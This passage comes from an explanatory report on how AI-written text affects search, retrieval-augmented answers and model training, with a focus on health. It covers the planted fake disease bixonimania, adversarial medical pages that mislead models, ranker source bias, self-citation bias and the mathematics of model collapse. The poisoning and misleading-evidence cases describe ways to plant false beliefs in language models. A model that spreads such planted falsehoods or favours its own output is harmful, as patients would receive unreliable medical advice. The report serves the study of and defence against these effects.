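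One altered note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk", according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that false advice in discharge notes fooled models more often than false claims in social media conversations did. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, told HealthExec that for these models, "what matters is less whether a claim is correct than how it is written."

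The comparison may not support so strong a conclusion. Claims on social media are often familiar myths, and a model's training data may include refutations of them. The team invented the advice in the discharge notes, so no refutation of that exact advice would exist. Testing the same false sentence in both a note and a post would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the claim.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* found that larger models tended to be less susceptible to false claims, with exceptions. The models' greater tendency to accept false claims in discharge notes matters most for the loop inside hospitals, where a model is unlikely to catch an error that reaches it in clinical prose.

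### The ethics of a fake disease

Planting a fake disease online can mislead people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted doctors and patients to make the test as harmless as possible, and according to the Upworthy article, she worked closely with an ethics consultant. The invented condition was mild, and the suggested remedy was glasses that filter blue light.

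Some risk remained. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, which can be contagious. Someone with a real infection could have read a chatbot's answer, bought the glasses and put off seeing a doctor. The jokes in the papers offered no protection, because a person who asks a chatbot about sore eyes sees only its answer.

The test can also be criticized for continuing after chatbots had repeated the claim in April 2024. The second preprint, which the Cureus paper cited, appeared in May. Stopping after the chatbots' first answers would have kept the disease out of that journal, but it would also have left the failure of the journal's checks undiscovered. Osmanovic Thunström considers that failure a large part of the point. She has said the experiment was meant to show that any system can be infiltrated and that researchers should read what they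 cite.

She also argues that people with worse motives could already be exploiting the same weakness. This is a good reason to run such tests, but it does not settle how long the false pages should stay up.

The server withdrew the second preprint on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's article. The notice on *Bixonimania* says that its "fabricated and non-authentic content" does not represent valid research. The first preprint is also offline. Osmanovic Thunström plans to keep both papers available to curious people but not to AI crawlers. Withdrawal does not remove copies that crawlers made earlier or change models already trained on them.

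Medical jokes can resurface years later, even without a chatbot. In 2015 a satirical paper described "ectopia cordis interna", in which the patient's heart sits in the abdomen. Ten years later the journal Medicine published a case report of a man who supposedly had it. Research sleuths suspected that the authors had copied the satire's images. The journal retracted the report in August 2025, a week after Retraction Watch (2025) wrote about it.

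Guerra and colleagues chose their claims more cautiously. They rejected a made-up medical regimen because a stranger who found it might follow it, and they dropped conspiracy theories about hidden vaccine side effects to avoid feeding an existing debate. This made the test safer, but it can't show whether a search tool would be more careful with advice that could injure someone. Researchers can test dangerous claims more safely in a collection of documents that the public cannot search.

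## Experiments on retrieval from collections full of AI text

Researchers choose every document in a closed collection, so they know without a detector which ones a language model wrote. They can add AI-written pages in known amounts, ask the same questions again and compare the results.

### Source bias

Search systems rank documents in two main ways. A keyword ranker scores a document by the query words it contains, with more weight for rarer words. A neural ranker uses a language model, usually a small one, to compare the query's meaning with the document's. It can match the query "heart attack" to a page that contains "myocardial infarction" but not "heart attack".

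Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* that neural rankers tend to place AI-written text above human text with the same content, a tendency they named source bias. In their main test, they had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts and put the originals and the rewrites into one collection. They then searched it for evidence on 300 scientific claims and recorded how often each version of a correct abstract came first.

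| Ranker | Human version first | AI version first | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword) | 26.7% | 21.0% | +23.9% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% | −25.5% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% | −45.3% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% | −47.0% |
| monoT5 (neural, re-sorting BM25's top 100) | 19.7% | 39.7% | −67.3% |

The last column is the human figure minus the AI figure, divided by their average. In a blind check of 50 queries, the researchers and their colleagues judged the two versions equally relevant for every query, so differences in relevance do not explain why the AI versions ranked higher.

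The gap narrows when more results are counted. Over the first five, ANCE scored 32.7 for human abstracts and 37.7 for AI-written ones. A search tool that uses five documents would often retrieve both versions, so source bias matters most for tools that use only one or two.

The keyword ranker's preference for human text disappeared when ChatGPT did the rewriting. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain why this preference is unstable in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* They tested four keyword rankers on queries written by people and on the same queries reworded by GPT-4. The rankers returned more human-written documents for the original queries and more AI-written ones for the reworded queries, because they favour documents that share words with the query, regardless of who wrote them. An AI search tool that rewords a patient's question before searching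 could therefore shift even a keyword ranker's results towards AI-written pages.

### Where the preference comes from

Dai and colleagues suggested that neural rankers find AI text easier to process because models of a similar design wrote it. They supported this with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually appeared. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting each word was about as hard as picking from 20 equally likely words. AI-written abstracts had lower perplexity than the human originals. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a causal explanation based on this difference, in which rankers score text too highly when it is easy to predict.

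Later experiments point to the rankers' training instead. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the original result and noticed that every neural ranker behind it had been trained on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search queries and passages in which human annotators marked the relevant passages. Before that training, the ranker Contriever put the human version of a correct abstract first for 27.7% of the claims and the AI version first for 22.7%. After it, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other rankers without this training leaned towards AI text in one collection and towards human text in another.

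Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the trained rankers themselves, whereas the earlier work had used a separate language model. Perplexity measured this way agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance, which weakens the perplexity explanation.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 rankers on 14 collections and traced the bias to training. Their explanation is that the passages annotators marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more fluent than the rest and slightly more specific in their vocabulary. A ranker trained to pick out those passages can learn to reward these qualities as well as relevance, and AI-written text tends to share them.

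It is plausible that rankers favor polished text, but across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between a document's perplexity and its score was only between −0.02 and −0.03. Any such preference must therefore depend mostly on features that perplexity doesn't capture.

Three of the 14 collections are biomedical, and in each the researchers paired human passages with AI-written counterparts. On the Covid collection, five rankers trained on relevance labels gave AI-written passages 57% to 67% of the top five places, with higher places weighted more heavily. On the other two, which cover nutrition and scientific claims, the share was 51% to 54%. General-purpose models, which are trained on broader mixtures of text, gave AI-written passages 49% to 62% on the Covid collection.

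Source bias therefore depends on the ranker and the collection, so we can't infer from laboratory results how Google or Bing behaves. In the Bing audit described earlier, mostly AI-written sites ranked slightly lower than others. But those sites had different content from their competitors, so the audit doesn't rule out source bias between equally good pages.

Large language models can also judge or reorder documents, and the evidence on whether they favour AI text is mixed. In one test with rewritten MS MARCO documents, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no strong bias towards AI text in a model's relevance scores, even though the judge and the rewriter came from the same model family. However, in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, researchers told three models who had written each source and found that the models could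 favour sources labelled as human when choosing what to cite.

### The spiral of silence

A small advantage in ranking could grow if AI models use search results to write the next batch of pages. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this with 200 questions from each of four general-knowledge collections. They started with only human-written documents, then added answers that five language models had written without searching. From then on, the models answered each question using the top search results, and their answers joined the collection for the next round. The simulation ran for ten rounds.

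The AI text improved retrieval at first. A keyword ranker found the correct answer in its top five results for 82.0% of the questions in one trivia collection, up from 62.5%. But AI-written documents soon dominated the results. In the first round, a popular neural ranker gave them more than 80% of the top five places. By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

Between the first round and the last, the score for retrieving a correct document in the top five results fell by an average of 21.4% on one collection and 19.4% on another, but the models' own accuracy hardly changed.

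Those two results are consistent when the questions are split by whether the models answered correctly. Correct documents filled the search results if the models knew the answer, but if they didn't, each round added more wrong documents, which pushed the correct human-written page out of the top five. By the end, the top search results almost always contained the right answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost never did for the others. Few answers changed between right and wrong after the early rounds.

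A person who doubts a chatbot's health answer and searches for a second opinion may therefore find the same mistake. Measuring average accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the number of wrong answers stays the same while the evidence against them becomes harder to find.

Chen and colleagues took the name from Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's 1974 theory that people keep quiet when they believe others disagree with them. Here human writers go unheard because their pages rank too low. The fall below 10% is partly a result of the experiment's design. If each of the five models added one document per question in every round, ten rounds would produce 50 documents written for that exact question, enough to fill the top 50, and no new human pages were added. The 2023 models were also much weaker than today's, so the share of wrong answers was probably higher than it would be now.

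### Adding pages one at a time

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), researchers at the search company Naver, ran a more closely controlled test in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then had GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, act as a search-marketing specialist and write 20 more pages per question, combining material from the Google pages and working in their most distinctive keywords. The researchers added these pages one at a time. At each step, a ranker chose ten pages, and another copy of GPT-5-nano wrote an answer from them.

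They tracked AI-written text at three points:

- Pool contamination is the AI-written share of all the pages available for a question.
- Exposure contamination is the AI-written share of the ten pages that the ranker chooses.
- Citation contamination is the AI-written share of the pages that the answer cites.

| Pool contamination | Ranker | Exposure contamination | Citation contamination | Correct answers |
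|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keyword | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 0% | Model-based | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | Keyword | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 33% | Model-based | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | Keyword | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 50% | Model-based | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | Keyword | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| 67% | Model-based | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

In the 50% rows, the pool held ten Google pages and ten AI-written ones, so a ranker that favored neither kind would choose five of each on average. The keyword ranker chose nearly seven AI-written pages, and the model-based ranker, again GPT-5-nano, chose between seven and eight. More than three-quarters of the citations went to AI-written pages, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before, at around 70%.

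The exposure figures of 33% look modest because each question had only five AI-written pages, which could fill at most half of the ten places. On average, the rankers chose more than four of the five.

Part of this rise may be justified by accuracy. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checked each page against the known answer and rated 66.8% of the AI-written pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the Google pages. Combining several pages evidently tended to recover the right answer. With ten pages of each kind, an average question has about 6.7 correct AI-written pages and 5.2 correct Google pages. A ranker that put correct pages first and otherwise ignored their origin would fill about 56% of its top places with AI text.

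The remaining gap, from 56% to 68% or 76%, must have other causes. The keyword ranker doesn't assess whether an answer is correct, so its choices probably reflect the keywords that the researchers had told the model to include. For the model-based ranker, relevance, neat organisation and a bias towards its own style are all possible causes. To separate the effect of AI authorship from that of search marketing, the experiment would have needed pages that human marketers wrote from the same material and instructions.

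Yu and colleagues also counted all the Google pages as free of AI text. Given how much of the web is now AI-written, some of them probably weren't, in which case the true AI share would be higher than the table shows, even in its first two rows.

In a second arm, the researchers added deliberately misleading pages. GPT-5-nano wrote engaging pages without using the Google results, then replaced facts in them with plausible errors. These pages made up 14% of the keyword ranker's results when they were a third of the pool, 24% when they were half and 19% when they were two-thirds. They made up less than 0.1% of the model-based ranker's results. With either ranker, at most 0.5% of citations went to misleading pages.

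This result is reassuring about crude falsehoods, but the test was easier than it sounds. The misleading pages had not borrowed keywords or material from the originals, which put them at a disadvantage. The checking model also rated 38% of them correct, presumably because some of the altered facts were irrelevant to the question. With the keyword ranker, answer accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, though chance may explain some of this small drop. A misleading page could still harm an answer without being cited if it displaces a better page.

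Yu and colleagues use "retrieval collapse" for a two-stage process in which AI-written pages first crowd out other sources, and low-quality or malicious ones then get in. Their experiment supports the first stage for pages written to rank well. It doesn't test whether the first stage leads to the second, because each arm started over with the clean Google pages. Someone could test this by filling a pool with accurate AI-written pages and then adding a few false ones in the same style.

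### When a model retrieves its own answers

Answers based on a collection can stay accurate and still become more alike. In the *RAG Collapse* simulations introduced in the first section, a model retrieves articles made from its own earlier answers. Gregory Druck and Ethan Smith measured how far the answers converge by asking the model the same question ten times in each round, and they made new articles from one or more of the answers.

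Some questions asked for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same items. The rest were open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding, and counted as collapsed when a model classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases of each other.

The researchers tried three designs, and the table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 comparison questions and 57 open-ended ones.

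| Design | What happens to the references in each round | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Open-ended questions collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All (10 rounds) | New articles replace all of them | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| Replace One (20 rounds) | A new article replaces one of them | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Search (30 rounds) | A new article joins the pool, and a search picks ten extracts | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |

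Further runs used more questions and other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of all 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% had collapsed before any new article appeared, so the articles can't have caused every collapse. In a control with no self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as they ordinarily do from one response to the next.

A single article had a large effect. In the Replace One design, 23% of comparison questions had collapsed after the model's first article replaced one reference, compared with 29% when its articles replaced all of them.

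AI authorship alone doesn't explain this. A detector classified about 40% of the original web references for these questions as AI-written, but only 3% of the questions were collapsed at the start. The model cited human-written originals 7.4% of the time, AI-written originals 9.4% and its own articles 38.9%. Druck and Smith interpret this as self-bias, a model's preference for its own output.

The self-written articles might have been better than the originals because they answered the exact question, so the researchers had GPT-5.2 score every reference and kept only those with full marks for relevance, organisation and directness. The model still cited its own articles 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%. After adjusting statistically for all eight quality scores, the researchers estimated an advantage of 26 percentage points for self-written articles and found none for other AI-written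 text.

This is good evidence that something about a model's own articles attracts citations, but the term "self-bias" may overstate the result. Each article repeats an answer that the model had just drawn from almost the same references. A person who read the same sources twice would also tend to agree with their own earlier summary. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they can't separate agreement with the content from a preference for the style. They suggest giving the model an article in its own style with a different answer, or an article by another model. The second test matters more for the open web, where pages about a disease could come from many different chatbots.

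Chance partly determines which items survive. In nine runs of one question, a different set of items survived each time. Items that few of the ten first answers mentioned usually disappeared, and even those that all ten mentioned dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. Questions whose first answers named more items were somewhat more resistant to collapse.

The simulations probably exaggerate the speed of any real convergence. One model wrote every new page, and nobody else published anything. In two of the three designs, the model was certain to receive its own articles. The Search design did not guarantee this, and its collapse rate for GPT-5.2 Chat was lower but still about 75%. Both researchers work for Graphite, the search-marketing agency mentioned earlier, and took some of the questions from its own tool for tracking AI answers, so the questions lean towards what marketers care about.

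### Which health questions could collapse

Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, because agreement on those is desirable. For example, a chatbot should always give the same maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult. The danger with such questions is agreement on a wrong answer, which the spiral-of-silence simulation addresses more directly because it used questions with known answers.

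The closest medical match to the restaurant question is one about choosing a clinic, such as "Which are the best fertility clinics in Manchester?" A clinic that appears in three answers out of ten could vanish from all of them. Choosing a treatment for chronic back pain or mild depression is similar, because several options are reasonable, the evidence is mixed, and the best choice depends on the patient. If every answer lists the same four treatments, someone for whom none of them has worked may never learn of a fifth.

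A patient may have one true diagnosis, but a good answer to "why am I always tired?" lists several possibilities, including rare ones. If rare conditions behave like the less common items in the simulations on restaurants and video games, they would drop out first, but nobody has run the simulation on diagnoses. Medical training might make a model keep a fuller list, or the model might shorten it to the few common causes that appear in every article.

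### AI-written documents and medical questions

None of these simulations gives separate results for health. Two other teams tested how AI-written documents affect answers to medical questions. Their results differed greatly because one team used text meant to inform and the other used text meant to mislead.

*To Generate or to Retrieve?* (Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-written text helped models answer exam questions. A medical language model wrote five background passages for each of thousands of questions, and smaller models read them before answering. The passages raised accuracy by up to about 16 percentage points for models that had seen only a couple of worked examples. Adding AI-written passages to collections of human text also improved search-based answers, by up to about six points. Neural rankers clearly favoured the AI-written passages over the human ones.

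The rankers' preference for AI text could therefore improve answers to exam questions, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The medical model was trained on 4.8 million academic papers, 30,000 medical books, and practice questions from two of the three exams. It wrote each passage for the exact question, and was often given the multiple-choice options too. A chatbot-written page on a clinic's website isn't tailored to a particular patient's question, and the chatbot that wrote it may have less medical knowledge than the one that uses it as a source.

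Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) examined the opposite case in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They took 49 questions about treatments, 22 of them on Covid, from a public test of health misinformation in search. For each question, experts had sorted real web pages into helpful and harmful ones. The researchers also used six types of AI-written false documents, such as helpful pages with their facts reversed and pages written from scratch to defend the wrong answer. They gave the documents directly to six language models, so the results concern how models read documents, not how search systems rank them.

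A single harmful page greatly reduced accuracy when it was the only source. On the 27 general medical questions, when the user's wording leaned towards the right answer, GPT-4.1 reached the correct conclusion 92.5% of the time without any document but only 50.9% of the time with one harmful human-written page. GPT-5 fell from 85.2% to 47.4%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 70.4% to 32.0%. AI-written pages created from scratch to defend the wrong answer reduced accuracy even more than the human-written ones. A helpful page raised all three models to about 97%.

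The models resisted false claims about Covid better than false ones about other conditions. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers gave Covid special attention in safety training. If so, the models' behaviour on well-known myths is a poor guide to how they would handle an unfamiliar claim, such as one about a thyroid drug.

The researchers then mixed good and bad documents and found that models could mostly keep to the correct answer when helpful evidence was present. The single-document results therefore matter most for the data voids described earlier, such as searches for a newly marketed supplement, where no sound page competes with the seller's.

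## The mathematics of training on model output

In the retrieval experiments, each model stayed the same while the documents it could retrieve changed. Training on AI-written text changes the model itself, and that model may then write text that its successor is trained on. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can build up over successive models. Theorists study it in systems much simpler than a chatbot, where they can calculate each step.

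### How a rare disease drops out

Suppose a disease appears in a share p of all clinical notes, and a developer takes a random sample of n notes. Each note lacks the disease with probability 1 − p, so for the whole sample:

probability of no case = (1 − p)^n

If a disease appears in 1 in 10,000 notes, a sample of 10,000 notes should contain one case on average, but there is about a 37% chance that it contains none. It would take about 30,000 notes to have a 95% chance of at least one case. A disease that appears in 1% of notes would practically never be missing from a sample of 10,000.

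Suppose a model learns the frequencies in the sample perfectly and writes 10,000 notes, and the next model learns only from those notes. Researchers call this "replacement" because model output takes the place of earlier data. If the first sample had no case, the first model never mentions the disease, and no later model can learn about it. If the sample had exactly one case, the first model learns the correct frequency, but its notes again have a 37% chance of leaving the disease out.

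The share of such chains that have lost the disease grows with each round, from 37% after the first sample to 53% after the second, 73% after the fifth and 84% after the tenth. The disease tends to become too common in the chains where it survives, so its average frequency across all chains stays at 1 in 10,000. Biologists call the same process genetic drift when a rare gene variant disappears from a small population by chance.

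A developer has only one chain of models, and the average over many chains may not reflect how that one turns out. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes defining collapse by the probability that a single chain ends up far from the truth.

The losses also add up across diseases. If 1,000 diseases each appear in 1 note in 10,000, together they account for a tenth of all notes. The first sample would miss about 370 of them, and about 840 would be gone after ten rounds.

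A real language model does more than count notes. It may retain information about a disease from earlier training, and it can describe combinations absent from its training data, so a lost disease could sometimes reappear in its output. But it can also make errors that a perfect counter would not.

### The Nature paper

The subject became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in Nature by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, who distinguish three sources of error. The first is the sampling error described above, which shrinks as samples grow. The second arises when the model is too simple to represent the data, and the third when the training procedure fails to find the best fit.

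Hodgkin lymphoma, for example, is most common in young adults and again in older people. A model that can represent ages only as a single bell curve would put too many cases in middle age and too few at the two peaks, however many records it was trained on.

Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. In the notes example, late collapse would end with every note describing the same condition. The chance that a given condition is the one that remains equals its original share of the notes.

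A similar result holds for measurements that follow a bell curve. Each round estimates the mean and variance from a fixed number of values, then draws new values from the fitted curve. As the rounds continue, the variance shrinks toward zero and the expected squared distance between the fitted and original curves grows without limit.

Suppose the values are blood pressures with a standard deviation of 15, and each round uses 100 of them. After 100 rounds, the typical standard deviation would be about 9, so very high and very low readings would be rarer. The mean would also drift, with a root-mean-square change of about 15 points across many chains. Most real chains would be much shorter, since nobody has trained 100 generations of chatbots.

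For the language experiment, the team fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then wrote the next 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) after each 64-token block of that text, producing an AI-written collection of the same size. The next model trained on that collection, and the process repeated for up to nine rounds.

In one setting, later models got none of the original text. *Position*, a critical review of the field by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), reports that these models' perplexity on real text, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In the other setting, each round included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. Those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole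 difference.

The output became less varied, as later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also wrote some text that it would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers to continue, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

The team generated the text with beam search, which probably sped this up because it looks for highly likely continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

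### What changes when the old data stay

Old web pages remain alongside new ones, so replacement describes the web poorly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) studies accumulation, in which each round adds model output to everything collected before.

The proof uses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. For example, a model might predict a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and kidney function. In each round, the fitted model generates doses with some random noise, and the next model estimates the weights again.

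Under replacement, each new estimate is the previous estimate plus an independent error. The variances of these errors add, so after n rounds the expected squared error is n times that of the first model.

Under accumulation, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the pool. The model fits the whole pool, so the fresh error moves the estimate by only 1/i as much:

new estimate = old estimate + fresh error / i

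Squaring turns 1/i into 1/i², and the total error becomes:

first model's error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.645), no matter how many rounds follow. The first model's error is σ²d / (T − d − 1), where σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of patient features and T is the number of patients in each round.

A larger dataset explains only part of the difference. In a third regime, each model trains only on its predecessor's output, but the amount of output grows every round to match the size of the accumulated pool. The error then grows slowly, roughly as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

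| Round | Replacement | AI output only, growing amount | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that every round adds the same amount of data, and that the random errors are independent. It also assumes that no new human data arrive, which makes the result conservative for the web, where people keep adding text. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to a wide family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression, for large datasets.

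Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on simple children's stories. The models had 9 to 125 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Error rose with each round when model output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the test started from AI text, and the stories' subject matter was much less varied than medicine.

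Accumulation also keeps mentions of the rare disease in the pool, but only if the first sample contained one, because notes from that sample are never removed. The risk of losing the disease entirely therefore stays at 37%, the chance that the first sample missed it. Without accumulation, the risk rises to 84% after ten rounds.

A model can lose detail even when its average error stays bounded. When the team trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but later models no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. An unusual symptom could disappear from model-written health text in the same way, with little change in average error.

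### When more data stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They also used regression, but assumed that the AI-written examples follow a slightly wrong rule. In the simplest case, with many more examples than features, the error on real data is approximately:

error ≈ σ²d/n + a²c²

Here n is the total number of examples, a is the AI-written share, and c² measures how far the AI's rule is from the true one. The fitted rule ends up a fraction a of the way from the true rule to the AI's rule, so its squared distance from the true rule is a²c². More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which leaves a floor on the error that Dohmatob and colleagues call strong model collapse.

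They warn in their abstract that as little as 1% AI data can be enough to cause it. At 1%, though, the floor is only one ten-thousandth of c², rising to a hundredth at 10% and a quarter at 50%. *Context Collapse* (2026), a short survey, gives 0.1% as the critical share. Neither figure is a threshold in the formula, since any fixed share creates a floor, however low.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. In the accumulation proof, the model's errors come from limited samples and shrink when each round has more data. In the strong-collapse proof, the AI examples are wrong in a consistent direction, so adding more of them repeats the error. For example, if chatbots err in different directions about a drug's dose, the errors may largely cancel out, but if they all recommend hormone treatment too early, more of their text won't correct the mistake.

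Giving AI-written examples less weight lowers the floor on the model's error. But with plenty of real data, the best weight for them approaches zero. Weighting also requires knowing which examples are AI-written. In the theory, a given amount of bad data can harm larger models more, though this can reverse once a model is large enough relative to its dataset.

The team's language experiment gives weaker support than the proof. They mixed children's stories with versions written by a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Moderate amounts of AI text slowed improvement. The researchers expected a plateau at larger scale but did not observe one.

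### A steady supply of human text

People still write new health pages, and developers usually can't separate them reliably from AI-written ones. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) presents a theorem for this situation, in which each round adds a mixture of human and AI data to the pool and training treats all the data alike.

One result applies to data that follow a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each round contributes the product of two numbers, the human share of the new batch and that batch's share of the whole pool. The fitted curve converges to the true one if and only if the sum of these products grows without limit as the rounds continue.

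If all batches are the same size, the newest makes up roughly 1/t of the pool in round t. If 1% of every batch is human, the sum is about 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the errors eventually disappear. They also disappear if the human share falls as slowly as 1/log t. If it falls as fast as 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

This requirement is weaker than in some earlier work. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability. The new theorem starts from different assumptions, and its "eventually" can mean a very long time.

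The estimated mean improves at the normal rate as long as less than half of each new batch is AI-written, and more slowly above half. Halving the squared error normally takes about twice as much data. The theorem implies that it takes about four times as much when 75% of each batch is AI-written, and about 32 times as much at 90%. Detecting AI text is therefore useful even when collapse can be avoided.

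Experiments by Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, also suggest that a moderate supply of human text greatly limits the degradation. Wang fine-tuned GPT-2 on encyclopedia text over seven rounds, mixing model output with fresh human text each time. Perplexity started at 33.5. After seven rounds, it was 0.9 points higher than in an all-human control when a quarter of the text was AI-written, 2.4 points higher when half was, and 5.1 points higher when three-quarters was. With no human text, it was 93.5 points higher.

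*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) examines models that generate data by gradually removing noise, a method common in image generation. It proves that truncation, a technical error in this process, can by itself cause progressive drift even when each round of training includes fresh human data.

### Many models learning from one another

On the web, a model learns from the output of many others. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on it. They count a model as collapsed if its error becomes unboundedly larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

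In the theorem, whether a model collapses depends on which models learn from which others. If three chatbot companies start with human data but then train only on each other's output, their models' errors grow without limit. A hospital model trained on 90% human records and 10% text from one of these companies will also eventually collapse.

A model trained entirely on AI text can still be safe if all that text comes from models with a continuing link to stable sources such as human data. The proof covers linear regression and a broad class of other statistical methods. It assumes that each source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the data for the model that learns from it, and that the amount of data per round does not grow too fast. A group of companies with no link to outside data is unlikely on the public web, but a hospital could isolate its note-writing tools in this way by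 training them only on their own notes.

Wang's main contribution is an epidemic model of the same problem. It divides both datasets and AI models into clean, contaminated and cleaned-up groups. Contaminated models "infect" datasets by adding text to them, and contaminated datasets infect models during training. As with a disease, contamination spreads if the reproduction number R₀ is above 1:

R₀ = √[ β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) ]

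The β terms are the monthly rates at which datasets (D) and models (M) become contaminated. The γ terms are the rates of cleaning or retraining, and the μ terms are the rates at which old datasets and models go out of use. Wang's R₀ is 2.62 with baseline values, 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one.

These numbers are illustrations, as Wang says. The contamination rate for datasets comes from six estimates of AI text on the web. Wang describes the last estimate, 74% for April 2025, as a projection from the earlier ones, not an independent measurement. It happens to match the Ahrefs figure for that month, which included new pages with any amount of AI text.

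In this model, a dataset counts as infected when it contains enough AI text to measurably reduce quality, but nobody knows how much that is for health text. The formula helps show that cleaning datasets can also protect AI models, but an R₀ of 2.62 doesn't mean that bad medical advice is spreading across the web like an epidemic.

Wang also tested whether training on text from several models is safer than training on text from one. When all the training text was AI-written, using five source models instead of one reduced the added perplexity from 87.6 to 85.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When half the text was human-written, the difference disappeared. All the source models were versions of GPT-2, so this is a weak test of diversity. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports a benefit from diversity.

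"Knowledge collapse" is a narrowing of ideas in society, which could happen even if no model trained on AI text. In a model proposed by the political scientist Andrew Peterson, people can learn from the full range of human sources or, more easily, from an AI that favours common views. If too many choose the easier option, public knowledge narrows towards those common views. In medicine, this could happen if doctors stopped reading case reports because a chatbot's summary was quicker, and then wrote fewer reports of their own about unusual patients.

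### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of the disagreement is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, including a catastrophic rise in average error, any rise at all, a rise without limit, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of invented cases.

The same result can count as collapse under one of these definitions but not under another. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that collapse had been avoided, because error had stopped rising.

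The Nature paper uses "model collapse" in more than one sense. In its bell-curve proof, the distance from the true distribution grows because the mean wanders, not because the variance shrinks, so the proof doesn't measure how fast rare cases vanish.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated that, when a model simply learns frequencies, as in the disease example, the expected number of rounds before total collapse is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. They estimate that developers using all the text on the web could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

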